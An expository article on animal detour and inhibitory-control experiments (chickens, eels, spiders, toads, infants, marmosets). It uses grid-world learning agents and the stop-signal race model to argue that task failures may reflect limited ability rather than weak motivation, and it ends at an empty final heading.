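# Detour and inhibitory-control tasks: when failure reflects limited ability, not weak motivation

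## What detour tasks are and why failures are hard to read

In a detour task, a barrier blocks the direct path to a reward, and the subject has to go or reach around it. The reward is usually food, often visible behind glass, clear plastic or wire. Psychologists have given these tests to animals since the start of the twentieth century, and later to human infants as well, and many subjects fail them. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviews the early experiments of the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, in which dogs and chimpanzees usually went around a wire fence, while chickens often tried to get at the food straight through it.

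A chicken that keeps pushing at a fence with food behind it is clearly trying to reach the food, so indifference is a poor explanation for its failure. It may not have worked out that there is a way round, or it may know the way but be unable to stop pushing. If the barrier is a clear panel, the bird may not register that anything solid is in front of it. All of these can produce the same score. Under some scoring rules, a bird that has just eaten and wanders off can get that score too.

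Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath counted at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species, but found "surprisingly little agreement" about the cognitive requirements of a successful detour.

### The main tasks

In some detour tasks the subject moves its whole body around the barrier, and in others it only reaches around with a limb or beak. Barriers may be straight or bent into an L, J, U or V, and they may be solid, fully transparent, or a mesh or fence with bars running one way or both. The starting point also matters, since dogs and goats get around a V-shaped fence more easily when they start inside the V than outside it. Kabadayi and colleagues also separate tasks in which the reward stays visible from those in which it drops out of sight once the subject sets off. Researchers mostly use tasks with a visible reward to study whether an animal can hold back a direct approach, and tasks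 in which the reward disappears from view to study memory and route planning.

A *barrier task* puts a wall, fence or panel between subject and reward. Dewulf, Garcia-Co and colleagues (2025) used one to test young chickens, quails, gulls and canaries in *Do ecological valid stop signals aid detour performance?* Each bird waited in a start box, looked into the arena through a clear door for fifteen seconds, and then had two minutes to get around a clear perspex panel with painted bars to a bowl of food directly behind it. The experimenters scaled the apparatus to each species' leg length, because distance to the reward affects how hard it is to turn away from it.

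The *cylinder task* is the most common detour task. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube of the same shape, set crosswise so that its wall faces the approaching animal. The animal still has to go to an open end, but now it can see the food directly in front of it. Because the animal has already practised the correct movement, researchers attribute new errors to a failure to hold back the direct reach. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any drop in performance between an opaque barrier and a transparent one. This inference depends on the animal knowing that the clear wall is solid, which practice with an opaque tube does not teach.

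In the *A-not-B task*, the subject finds food several times at place A, then watches the experimenter put it at place B. Searching at A is then an error. Nothing blocks the path, so there is no literal detour, but researchers group the task with detour tasks because the subject again has to suppress a strong response, in this case one learned in earlier trials. Both the A-not-B task and the reaching tasks that the cylinder task is based on go back to the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget's work on how infants come to understand that hidden objects still exist. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers on animals in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. The cylinder task made up 31.3% of their sample, barrier tasks 17.6% and the A-not-B task 8.8%.

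Kabadayi and colleagues illustrate several other common set-ups:

| Set-up | What the subject must do |
|---|---|
| Plexiglas hole | Reach through one of two holes in an upright clear panel |
| Swing door | Open the door farther from the reward; pushing the nearer one knocks the reward out of reach |
| Object retrieval | Reach into a clear box through its one open side, which the experimenter can turn between trials |
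| Delayed detour | Go down an opaque corridor and pick the one exit of two that leads to the reward |
| Four-compartment box | Turn away from the reward and choose among four openings, two of which lead to it |
| Detour choice | Turn away from a reward on a tower and choose the one pole of two that leads there |

### What experimenters score

The usual measure in the cylinder task is the percentage of trials in which the animal's first attempt is correct. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) counts a trial as a pass if the animal goes to either opening and takes the food, and as a failure if it tries to take the food through the wall. An animal that touches the wall, then moves along to the end and eats, fails the trial but still gets the food. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that the animal loses very little by making this mistake. In the swing-door task,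 an animal that makes the same kind of mistake loses the food.

Barrier tasks more often measure time. Dewulf and colleagues measured latency, the time from when a bird left the start box until its head passed the edge of the barrier, and persistence, the total time its head spent in a narrow strip in front of the barrier. The two measures ranked the species differently. Canaries took longer than chickens to get around the barrier, about 7.4 seconds compared with 4.6 in the fitted model, but they went around without entering the strip in 48% of trials, compared with 17% for chickens. A slow bird may have hesitated or looked around without being stuck. Persistence is also ambiguous, because a bird that stands in the strip and looks scores the same as one that pushes.

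An experiment on migrating eels shows how much the failure rate can depend on how trials are scored. De Russi, Lanzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in inhibitory control may influence how endangered eels deal with river barriers*, placed thirteen young eels in a tank with a current and set a C-shaped grid in their way. Eels at that stage strongly tend to swim against the current. They typically got caught in the barrier in 80% of trials, but they always backed out and went around it, with a median delay of about four seconds. Most of these trials are failures if scored by first contact with the barrier, but none are if scored by whether the eel got past it.

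The A-not-B task is usually scored only on whether the subject searched in the right place after the switch. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi and three co-authors criticised how a 36-species comparison had used the task. Each animal in that comparison had a single trial with three containers, and as the critics understood the procedure, a search in the middle container counted as a failure of inhibition. No animal had ever found food in the middle container, so none had a habit of searching there to inhibit. An animal that looked there had made some other mistake, perhaps of attention or memory.

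### Rerouting as a sign of purpose

Psychologists began studying detours because an animal that goes around an obstacle seems to be acting with a purpose. In 1901, Leonard Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to use the door to reach him. Edward Thorndike put wire and glass in front of chickens and fish. Both men argued that innate mechanisms alone could not explain a successful detour, because those mechanisms would send the animal straight at the goal.

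The philosopher and psychologist William James (1918) had already made the general argument in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never pass around its edge. Romeo goes just as directly to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive is an accident, whereas with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed" and the path can change without limit. James also compared air bubbles, which rise through water and lodge under an upturned jar, with a live frog, which swims back down from the same place and explores until it finds the rim. He concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them are "the mark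 and criterion of the presence of mentality".

A chicken pressing against a fence looks much like James's iron filings pressing against a card that separates them from a magnet. James infers purpose from the ability to find another route, but inferring a lack of purpose from a failure to find one is much less safe. A frog too weak to dive out from under a jar would stay there with the bubbles, but it would want air just as much. Other behavior can also provide evidence of purpose. An animal that fails at one fence may get food in many different ways elsewhere, whereas filings show no second method however the card and magnet are arranged.

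Inferring purpose from success has its own difficulties. James described frogs without cerebral hemispheres that found their way out from under a glass bell, and headless frogs that, after losing one foot, wiped acid off the knee with the other. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes inferred purpose in the spinal cord from the headless frogs' behavior. James reported their reasoning without judging whether it succeeded. More recently, Kabadayi and colleagues described robots tested in a version of the four-compartment box. Of 24 robots, 22 chose a compartment that led to the goal, with no preprogrammed map or other internal record of where the goal was. A correct choice can therefore come from something simpler than a remembered goal and a plan, though this result does not show how chicks solve the box.

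### Wanting, being able and holding back

A *goal* is the outcome toward which a subject directs its behaviour, such as eating the grain. Detour researchers often also use the word for the object behind the barrier, which is better called the reward. *Motivation* is how strongly the subject wants the reward during the test, and it varies with hunger, fear and the kind of food offered. *Ability* is what the subject could achieve in the task if it wanted the reward and tried fully; people who work on AI systems generally call this capability. A *prepotent response* is the action that a situation most strongly triggers, such as reaching straight for visible food. *Inhibitory control*, as Loyant and colleagues use the term, is the ability to control impulsive or previously learned behaviour in order to reach a more rewarding goal.

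Many papers use "self-control" for the same thing. The 36-species comparison, which used the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, has the word in its title. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to this and proposed a narrower meaning. In his account, a self-control task offers at least two options that the subject knows about. The subject would prefer one of them if all else were equal, but getting it requires extra waiting or effort. The marshmallow test fits, since a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. The cylinder task does not, because an animal that reaches at the wall gets no food, rather than a smaller meal sooner. Self-control can also involve continuing to act, such as staying at work longer for more pay.

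A child who takes one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two may simply prefer not to wait. But a bird that pecks at a clear tube with food inside has not chosen a worse reward over a better one, so we can't infer from its error how patient it is or how much it values the food.

To complete a detour, the subject must want the reward enough to act and recognise that there is a barrier it cannot pass through. It must then find a route, which may mean moving away from the food and losing sight of it. It must also stop the direct reach, or break it off once begun, and carry out the movement the route requires within the limits of its body. Some researchers divide these requirements differently. Dewulf and colleagues treat the barrier as a stop signal and divide the stopping of an action into detecting the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. On their account, a bird that does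 not notice the panel has already failed at the first stage of inhibition. *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* (2026) also criticises the habit of treating response inhibition as one ability that any of the usual tasks will measure.

### Checking whether the animal wanted the reward

Of these requirements, experimenters most often try to ensure motivation before the test begins. Dewulf and colleagues removed the feeders the evening before. During habituation, they timed how long each bird took to reach a bowl in front of an opaque barrier, so no detour was needed, and they excluded birds that did not visit the bowl on the last day. During testing, they also excluded any bird that neither went around the barrier nor came near it, because they thought it was probably unmotivated or in distress, and any bird that walked past without touching the food. Of the 147 gulls they started with,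 73 remained. Most of the birds lost would have counted as failed detours or false successes under looser rules.

The timing measure did not significantly predict how quickly the remaining birds completed the detour. This is weaker evidence against a role for motivation than it may appear, because the least willing birds were no longer in the sample and because the measure, as the experimenters acknowledge, mixes hunger with fear of the box and the urge to explore. More motivation also does not reliably improve scores, since a hungrier animal may find it harder to resist reaching straight for the food.

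Sometimes an animal's behaviour shows that it did not fail for lack of motivation. Dewulf and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which canaries never managed to detour around a barrier but repeatedly tried to reach the other side by flying over it, which the apparatus did not allow.

Differences between individuals are harder to interpret. De Russi and colleagues gave their eels a second test, in which clear plastic closed off a shelter. Eels that had spent longer stuck at the grid on their first trial also spent longer trying to get into the shelter (a rank correlation of 0.59). The eels were motivated by the current in one test and by a hiding place in the other, so the experimenters thought motivation was unlikely to explain both results and favoured a single underlying capacity for inhibition. The correlation is a rough estimate because it comes from only thirteen eels. Differences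 in how active or persistent the eels were in general could also produce it.

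## Why finding a route around a barrier can defeat an animal that wants the food

An animal usually reaches food by moving closer to it, but a barrier can make that the wrong thing to do. The route around the barrier may first lead away from the food, and it may pass behind something opaque, so the animal has to remember where the food was and turn back towards it at the right point. A hungry animal that is able to stop pushing at a fence can still fail to find the way around.

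### A U-shaped wall on a grid

In the grid below, the food (F) is at column 4, row 6, and an agent (A) is at column 4, row 4. Squares marked # are walls. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right.

```
row 7   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 6   .  .  .  F  .  .  .
row 5   .  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 4   .  #  .  A  .  #  .
row 3   .  #  .  .  .  #  .
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
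col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Without the wall, the food would be two steps away. The shortest open route takes twelve steps: two down, three left, four up along column 1 and three right, or the mirror image of this. The distance to the food, still counted as if there were no wall, rises one step at a time from 2 to 7, then falls to 0. The agent can't avoid this rise because every way out of the U passes below the end of an arm and into an outside column, and the distance on entering that column is at least 7.

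Suppose the agent only makes moves that reduce its distance to the food. The wall blocks the step up, and the other three steps all lead to squares at distance 3, so it stays where it is. If it can take the least bad move instead, it steps sideways, then steps back because that is the best move from there, and repeats this forever.

A planner can start from the food and label each open square with the number of steps to the food through open squares. The agent's square is labeled 12 and the three open squares next to it are labeled 11, so any of the three works as a first move. The planner then keeps moving to a lower-numbered square until it reaches the food. Both agents are trying to reduce their distance to the same food to zero, but only the planner's measure of distance accounts for the wall. Someone who watched only the first five moves would see the planner walking away from the food,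 and might well think the planner was the one that didn't want it.

Moving the food up a row in the grid would not free a pure distance-reducer, but distance can affect how quickly a real animal gets around a barrier. In *Perceptual and motivational aspects of detour behaviour in young chicks* (1994), Lucia Regolin, Giorgio Vallortigara and Mario Zanforlin put the cagemates of two-day-old chicks behind barriers, and the chicks got around faster when the cagemates were farther away or harder to see. The chicks' difficulty therefore depended partly on the shape of the route and partly on how strongly the sight of their companions drew them.

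### Stored values, predictions and planning

Often the animal already knows the place, and a barrier suddenly closes a path it has used many times. How it responds depends on what it has learned. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, studied this with simulated agents that learn from reward, including in a task based on the rat mazes of the psychologist Edward Tolman. An agent learns the shortest path from a start square to a reward, and then a barrier closes a square on that path. The agent discovers that it can no longer enter that square from the one next to it. The test is whether it then changes its route from the start without further practice.

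The *value* of a square is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. The simplest kind of learner, called model-free, stores an estimate of this value for each square and corrects it after every step. If it moves from square s to square s′ and receives reward R, the error in its estimate is

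δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and it adds a fraction α of that error to V(s). It keeps no record of which squares connect to which.

Suppose such an agent learned its values on the grid above before anyone built the wall, with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the food and γ = 0.9. A square n steps from the food then has the value 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so the agent's starting square is worth 0.9 and the square outside the wall at column 1, row 2 is worth 0.53. With the wall in place, the starting square is twelve steps from the food and should be worth only 0.31, but the agent still values it at 0.9. The outside square's value is still correct because its path to the food remains open. To escape, the agent would have to walk from squares it values highly to squares it values much less, so at first it behaves just like the distance-reducer.

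The agent can learn its way out, but slowly. If it steps sideways to a square with a stored value of 0.81, the error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. With α = 0.1, this lowers the value of the starting square from 0.9 to about 0.88. The agent has to make many useless moves before the values inside the U fall far enough for it to leave. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a similar proposal for animals by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which each failed attempt weakens the tendency to take the direct path until the tendency to take the indirect path is stronger.

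A planning, or model-based, agent stores which square each action leads to and where the rewards are, and works out values when it needs to choose. Once it knows that a square is closed, it can recalculate the value of every square, including those far from the barrier. Russek and colleagues stress that a model-free agent differs in kind, not in learning speed. However fast it learns, it generally has to travel from the start to the place that changed before its choices at the start can improve.

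The *successor representation* falls between the two. For each square s, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other square s′ in future, again giving less weight to later visits. If M(s, s′) is this expected number of visits and R(s′) is the reward at s′, then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

with the sum taken over all squares. If the food moves, the agent only has to change R, and all its values are right again for its usual way of moving about. If a wall goes up, M still includes visits that pass through the wall, and the agent needs new experience to correct them. Russek and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce this weakness: recalculating the predicted visits at the moment of choice, or updating them between moves by replaying remembered experience.

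| What the agent stores | If it learns that the food has moved | If it learns that a familiar path is closed |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each square | Has to relearn by travelling | Has to relearn by travelling |
| Expected future visits, and rewards | Can adjust at once | Has to relearn the visits |
| Where each action leads, and rewards | Can adjust at once | Can adjust at once |

All these agents get the same reward for reaching the same place, so when one takes the detour and another fails to, the difference must come from how they compute.

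De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared agents like these with nine rats and eighteen people. The rats ran on a square floor made of a hundred removable sections, and the people walked through a virtual copy of it. Both groups first learned to reach a hidden goal within 45 seconds with the whole floor in place. The rats earned chocolate milk at the goal and the people earned money. The experimenters then removed sections to create 25 layouts in turn, and gave ten trials on each from different starting points.

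The model-free agents tended to stay in one area when the gaps cut off their usual route, and often failed if the new route led away from the goal. Agents with a successor representation made similar mistakes at first but avoided dead ends after a few trials. Planning agents did best, although they had to explore whenever their map was out of date. The rats and people reached the goal more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five. The successor representation best explained their moves in 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's. People also showed some signs of planning in their early trials on a new layout.

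This comparison covers only three candidates, so the best of them may still be a poor description of what a rat's brain does. But the rats did improve within each layout. A rat that misses the goal on its first trials and finds it on later ones, for the same milk, probably wanted the milk all along and had not yet learned the new layout.

Habit can produce the same kind of failure around an ordinary barrier. In experiments reviewed by Kabadayi and colleagues, dogs that had repeatedly gone through a gap in a barrier were worse at going around the barrier once the gap was closed, while dingoes went around as efficiently as before. Thorndike's chickens made the opposite mistake and tended to ignore a shortcut after 75 to 80 trials on a roundabout path.

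### Keeping track of a goal that is out of sight

In *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) designed the four-compartment box to test whether a chick still knows where its goal is after losing sight of it. They raised 25 chicks separately, each with a small red plastic cylinder hanging in its cage. Chicks imprint on objects they see soon after hatching, meaning they form a strong attachment to them, so the cylinder served as a companion. It made no sound and gave off no smell that could guide the chicks.

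On its second day, each chick was put in a corridor with a small barred window at one end. Through the window it could see an identical cylinder half a metre away. The only exits were two openings halfway along the side walls. A chick that went through either opening lost sight of the cylinder and had to turn into a compartment on the cylinder's side or one on the far side. Five of the 25 chicks did not leave the corridor within ten minutes. Of the other 20, 18 chose a compartment on the cylinder's side.

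In a second experiment with 13 new chicks, the correct compartments had an opening that led to the cylinder, and each chick that reached it had fifteen seconds with it. Three chicks never left the corridor on the first trial, and nine of the other ten chose correctly. Over six trials, only 8 of the chicks' 60 choices were wrong. Most of the birds left the corridor through the left opening on some trials and the right on others, and turned the correct way in either case, which they could not have done if they had only learned to turn left.

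The chicks also got faster with practice. Regolin and colleagues attributed this more to declining fear of the box than to learning where the cylinder was, since the chicks had chosen the right direction from the start. The chicks' rearing and direction of search are evidence that they wanted to reach the cylinder, but this evidence doesn't cover the birds that stayed in the corridor. All five of those birds in the first experiment were males, which are known to freeze more often in unfamiliar places. Fear is therefore a likely explanation, but the researchers didn't separately test whether these birds wanted to reach the cylinder.

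The same researchers found stronger evidence that fear can hide a chick's abilities. In *Detour behaviour in the domestic chick* (1995), they made an object disappear behind one of two screens. Chicks searched behind the correct screen for a red ball they had imprinted on, but searched at random for a mealworm. When a cagemate was present, the chicks could use the mealworm's direction of movement too. A chick tested alone with the worm would have seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object.

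As the robots showed, a correct turn in this box does not prove that an animal remembers the goal. Potrich, Orsini and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species*, sought better evidence by watching what fish did after choosing. They first tested 48 damselfish of three coral-reef species in a standard box. Each fish watched four members of its own species through a grid for five minutes, then had ten minutes to leave the corridor and pick a compartment. Going by the reported test statistic, 34 of the 47 fish that completed the test chose the correct side on their first trial.

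The experimenters then built a larger box, in which each compartment extended beyond the companions' position. They tested 16 damselfish of one of the earlier species, 24 redtail splitfins and 24 zebrafish. This time 43 of 63 fish chose correctly at first, a count again calculated from the test statistic. Zebrafish that chose the correct side more often were also less likely to swim past the companions' position (a correlation of −0.52). Potrich and colleagues took this as a sign that zebrafish search where they last saw the shoal. The other two species showed no such correlation, and each fish had only four trials, so this is modest evidence that the fish remembered the location.

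These fish never reached their companions, so correct choices went unrewarded. Even so, their choices were not significantly worse on the second day of testing. This suggests they still wanted to join the group, though Potrich and colleagues did not measure that separately. In each experiment, one fish froze and never left the corridor.

### Choosing a route before setting out

*Portia* jumping spiders hunt other spiders and often take long indirect paths to reach them. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested whether *Portia fimbriata* can tell in advance which of two routes leads to prey. A spider started on top of a small tower, from which it could see a dead spider hanging above one of two dishes. A bent metal rod led up from the floor to each dish. The spider had to climb down, walk to the foot of a rod and follow it, and it could not see the prey again until it was well along the correct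 rod. In some arrangements, it first had to walk almost directly away from the prey, or past the start of the wrong rod.

Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders, each once, in one of twelve arrangements. Spiders that chose a rod usually chose the correct one, and the preference was statistically clear in five of the six pairs of arrangements. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson later tested fifteen species on a tower surrounded by water, with two walkways. All fifteen species chose the walkway that led to the prey more often than the other.

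Cross and Jackson think the spiders plan with an internal representation of the route. Kabadayi and colleagues note that other researchers explain the same choices without a plan. In that explanation, the choices come from how the spider scans its surroundings from the tower, with each step leading to the next. Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule, such as a preference for one direction, that predicted which arrangements the spiders would attempt.

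Tarsitano and Jackson checked the spiders' motivation unusually carefully. The spiders had gone ten days without food. After each test, the experimenters offered the spider live prey and kept the result only if it stalked that prey. Yet many of the spiders that passed this check chose neither rod, and 85% of these wandered around the base of the apparatus and walked off. The number of spiders that made a choice varied between arrangements, but the accuracy of their choices did not clearly vary. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider sets out only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence. If so, a spider that looks uninterested may not have found a route it is prepared to try.

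Time of day also affected whether spiders chose a rod. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only 5 of 64 did, and the experimenters left those hours out of the main analysis. In the wild, the species is most active early and late in the day. At noon, a spider may stalk prey right in front of it but be unwilling to make a long trip for similar prey, so the test with live prey shows some appetite but not necessarily enough for the detour.

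Even among the spiders that chose the correct rod, 35% gave up before reaching the dish. Nearly half of those on the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first upright section, although spiders could not see the prey from that point on either rod. How they recognised their mistake is unknown.

### Heading for the nearest gap

Toads can see much of the layout and still walk into a trap. In *Do Toads Plan Routes?*, Collett (1982) put rows of upright rods between green toads and a clear container of live mealworms. He used about fifteen toads, with 50 to 100 trials in most conditions. Faced with a single short fence, a toad would often walk to one end and then turn towards the worms, even when screens hid them as soon as it set off. The way it turned depended on whether the worms had been 10 or 22 centimetres behind the fence, so it had taken in their distance before it left.

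When Collett opened a gap in the fence, about 90% of the toads' approaches went to the gap. He then placed a second, unbroken fence behind the first, so the toads could only reach the worms by walking around both. They usually did this when neither fence had a gap. When the front fence had one, they headed for it in about half of the trials, and the second fence blocked them. Collett then closed off the space between the fences at both ends, so that the gap led into a cage. The toads went in as often as before. Like the agent in the U-shaped wall, they could then only get out by going back the way they had come.

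The toads could see the rear fence. When the front fence had two gaps, they tended to choose the one on the same side as an opening in the rear fence. But they did the same when the worms were in front of the rear fence, so the opening was of no use. Collett concluded that toads head for the most attractive gap, counting the ends of the fence as gaps, and go straight for the prey if there is no suitable gap. A gap is more attractive if it is wider, closer to the prey or closer to the direction the toad is facing. This rule works for most simple obstacles, but the toads did not seem able to check whether a gap led anywhere.

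Collett wrote that there was "never any doubt" that the toads were after the worms. During testing they ate only in the arena, usually no more than one worm at the start of a session and one at the end, and when a fence stopped them, they tried to push through it. A toad that walks into the cage has made some effort to reach its food, but in the wrong place.

The obstacle also affects how a toad behaves when it hasn't found a way around. At a chasm too wide to jump, toads almost never went around, even when there was a clear path to one side. They stopped at the edge or turned away. Judging their hunger by how hard they struggled would make the same toads seem eager for food at a fence but indifferent to it at a chasm.

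### Backing out and trying elsewhere

An animal can escape from a U-shaped barrier without a mental map if it gives up on a blocked path soon enough. De Russi and colleagues tested young eels that escaped from the C-shaped net this way, but the eels got no faster over five daily trials. They seem to have kept swimming into the net and then correcting themselves, with no sign that they had learned to steer around it from the start.

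A separate test of the same eels gives better evidence of how strongly they wanted to go upstream. The experimenters put them in a tank with three corridors, each with a current and a net across the upstream end. The eels typically entered a corridor within eight seconds and spent about 80% of the test in the corridors. When they could go no farther, they usually turned back in under twenty seconds, returned to the starting area and entered a corridor again about six seconds later. The median eel made 48 attempts.

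In about 80% of new attempts, the eels entered a different corridor from the one they had just left, compared with the 67% or so expected if they had picked among the three at random. They were therefore giving up on particular paths while still trying to get upstream. They failed every time because all three corridors were closed.

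## Holding back the direct reach, and how motivation affects it

Human infants can fail a detour task even when they seem to know the solution. The developmental psychologist Adele Diamond put a reward in a clear box with one open side and let infants see it through a closed side. Loyant and colleagues note that infants of about six to eleven months have great difficulty with this kind of task because they tend to reach straight for the reward and hit the wall. During part of that period, infants do better with an opaque barrier of the same shape.

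Infants do worse with a clear box than with an opaque one, even though the clear box lets them see the reward, so working out where the reward is doesn't seem to be their only problem. Kabadayi and colleagues describe this result as a mismatch between knowing and acting. The infant can reach around a wall and does so when it is opaque, but seeing the reward through a clear wall sets off a direct reach. On this account, the infant fails while trying hard to get the reward.

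Diamond also found that infants she tested every two weeks succeeded two to four weeks earlier than infants without that practice, so brain maturation doesn't fully explain the improvement. Infant rhesus monkeys improve in a similar way between their first and fourth months. Raven chicks begin to pass the cylinder task at about ten weeks. Before that age, they too do better with an opaque barrier than a clear one, and better with a fence than with fully clear plastic.

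Some of the infants' difficulty may come from the clear plastic. They see a free path, but their hand meets a surface, and some researchers think infants need experience to resolve that conflict. Comparing an opaque box with a clear one can't separate this problem from the effect of seeing the reward, because the clear box both shows the reward and makes the wall hard to recognise. A better test would vary how attractive the reward is and keep the barrier the same.

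### Monkeys with prefrontal damage

Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, causes similar errors in monkeys. Kabadayi and colleagues review experiments in which rhesus monkeys and marmosets had difficulty with transparent barriers after researchers removed or damaged parts of this region. In one experiment, Wallis and colleagues compared marmosets with damage in two different places.

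Marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, did worse than undamaged animals at reaching around a clear box. The damaged animals overcame this problem after extensive training with an opaque box of the same shape. Marmosets with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, learned to reach around the opaque box but had trouble doing the same with the clear one.

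Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal region helps a monkey hold back the direct reach and the lateral region helps it transfer a solution from one box to another. This complicates the interpretation of the cylinder task, where researchers usually attribute success with an opaque tube followed by failure with a clear one to poor inhibition. The marmosets with lateral damage showed much the same pattern, apparently because they didn't apply what they had learned to a box that looked different.

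The orbitofrontal group may have recovered because training with the opaque box made the movement around the side familiar enough to compete with the direct reach. The training probably didn't restore a lost ability to stop, since an opaque box gives no practice in resisting visible food. If familiarity explains the recovery, how much inhibition an animal needs depends partly on how well it has learned the alternative.

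These experiments don't measure how much the monkeys wanted the food, but a monkey that tries to reach food through a wall, like a chicken that pushes at a fence, evidently still wants it. Results from African green monkeys are harder to interpret because dopamine also affects how hard animals will work for a reward. Low dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, made these monkeys worse at tasks with transparent barriers.

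### A race between going and stopping

The psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the *race model* in 1984 to explain how people stop an action they are about to perform. They applied it to the *stop-signal test*. In a typical version, a person presses a button as soon as a shape appears. On some trials, a tone sounds shortly after the shape, and the person must try not to press.

The shape starts a "go" process and the tone starts a "stop" process. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* describes the two as independent runners. If the stop process finishes first, the person doesn't press, and if the go process finishes first, the press happens anyway. Let G be the time the go process takes, S the time the stop process takes, and D the delay between the shape and the tone. The unwanted press happens when

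G < D + S

A longer delay gives the go process a longer head start, so the person fails to stop more often. Researchers can't time S directly, because a successful stop produces no movement to measure, but they can estimate it from the model. In the simplest version, S is the same on every trial. Suppose a person's median go time is 600 milliseconds, and the person fails to stop on half of the trials when the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the shape. The stop process must then finish about 600 milliseconds after the shape appears, so S is about 400 milliseconds.

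Troisi, Vernouillet and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a Unitary Construct*, give the example of a bird that sets off towards some seeds and then sees a cat. The seeds start the go process and the cat starts the stop process. If the go process finishes first, the cat may eat the bird. Researchers have used the model to describe eye movements in monkeys, lever presses in rodents, pecking in pigeons and walking in sheep.

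Part 1 of *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* extends the model to several tasks, including barrier tasks and the A-not-B task. In a barrier task, the sight of food starts the go process. Several things could start the stop process: the barrier, the familiar test setting, a memory of earlier detours, or getting no food after pecking at the barrier. The food and the barrier are normally in view together, so D is close to zero. Troisi and colleagues compare this situation to that of a bird that has learned to eat brown nuts and ignore similar brown pebbles. This bird may hold back while choosing what to do, whereas the bird that sees the cat has to cancel a movement already under way.

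The same animal could therefore be good at one kind of stopping and poor at the other. *Response-inhibition during problem solving in sheep* draws a similar distinction. Sheep had already shown in a stop-signal test that they could interrupt a response they had begun, but the cylinder task requires them to hold back without a stop signal.

### A worked example

Suppose an animal's go time at a clear barrier averages 600 milliseconds and its stop time averages 500. These numbers are invented. Both times vary from trial to trial, independently and with a normal distribution, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. With no delay, the stop process usually wins by 100 milliseconds, which is one standard deviation. The chance of a direct reach is

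P(direct reach) = Φ((D + mean S − mean G) / 100) = Φ(−1) ≈ 16%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If the animal gets hungrier and its average go time drops to 450 milliseconds, the go process now finishes an average of 50 milliseconds before the stop process. The chance of a direct reach rises to Φ(0.5), or about 69%, even though the animal can stop as fast as before.

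Other changes can produce the same score:

| What changes | Mean go time | Delay | Mean stop time | Direct reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 ms | 0 | 500 ms | 16% |
| Stronger desire speeds up going | 450 ms | 0 | 500 ms | 69% |
| Stopping is slower | 600 ms | 0 | 650 ms | 69% |
| The animal notices the barrier late | 600 ms | 150 ms | 500 ms | 69% |
| Weak desire slows going | 800 ms | 0 | 500 ms | 0.1% |

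An experimenter who sees only that an animal reached directly in 69% of trials can't tell which of the three causes was responsible. In the last row, an animal that barely wants the food almost never reaches directly, and it could appear to have strong self-restraint if it eventually wandered around the barrier.

The prediction about hunger assumes that wanting the food more speeds up going but not stopping, and this assumption isn't part of the race model itself. If hunger took 150 milliseconds off both, the animal would still reach directly in 16% of trials. A hungry animal might well attend more closely to everything near the food, including the barrier.

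Stop-signal researchers can separate these possibilities because they can measure go times on trials with no signal and vary the delay before the signal on other trials. Ordinary detour tests don't allow either. Part 2 of *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals* acknowledges that the time an animal takes to get around a barrier reflects both going and stopping. *What We Can Learn from Horse Races* urges caution with tasks in which cognitive and motivational processes are hard to separate.

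The model has problems even in the tasks it was designed for. *Estimating the Time to Do Nothing* reviews evidence that the go and stop processes are not always independent, although the usual calculations assume they are. If a stronger urge to go also slowed the stop process, errors in the example would rise above 69%.

Practice also makes detour tasks harder to interpret. People keep making errors in a stop-signal test because they can't know when the signal will come, but an animal in a cylinder task can repeat whatever worked last time. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that song sparrows and parrots reached perfect scores after repeated trials and kept them up. By then, the sight of the food may no longer trigger a direct reach that the animal has to stop.

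Even early on, winning the race only prevents a mistake, and the animal still has to start moving the other way. The race also describes a single lunge better than a minute of pushing at a fence, because each failed push gives the animal another reason to stop.

### Food just behind the fence

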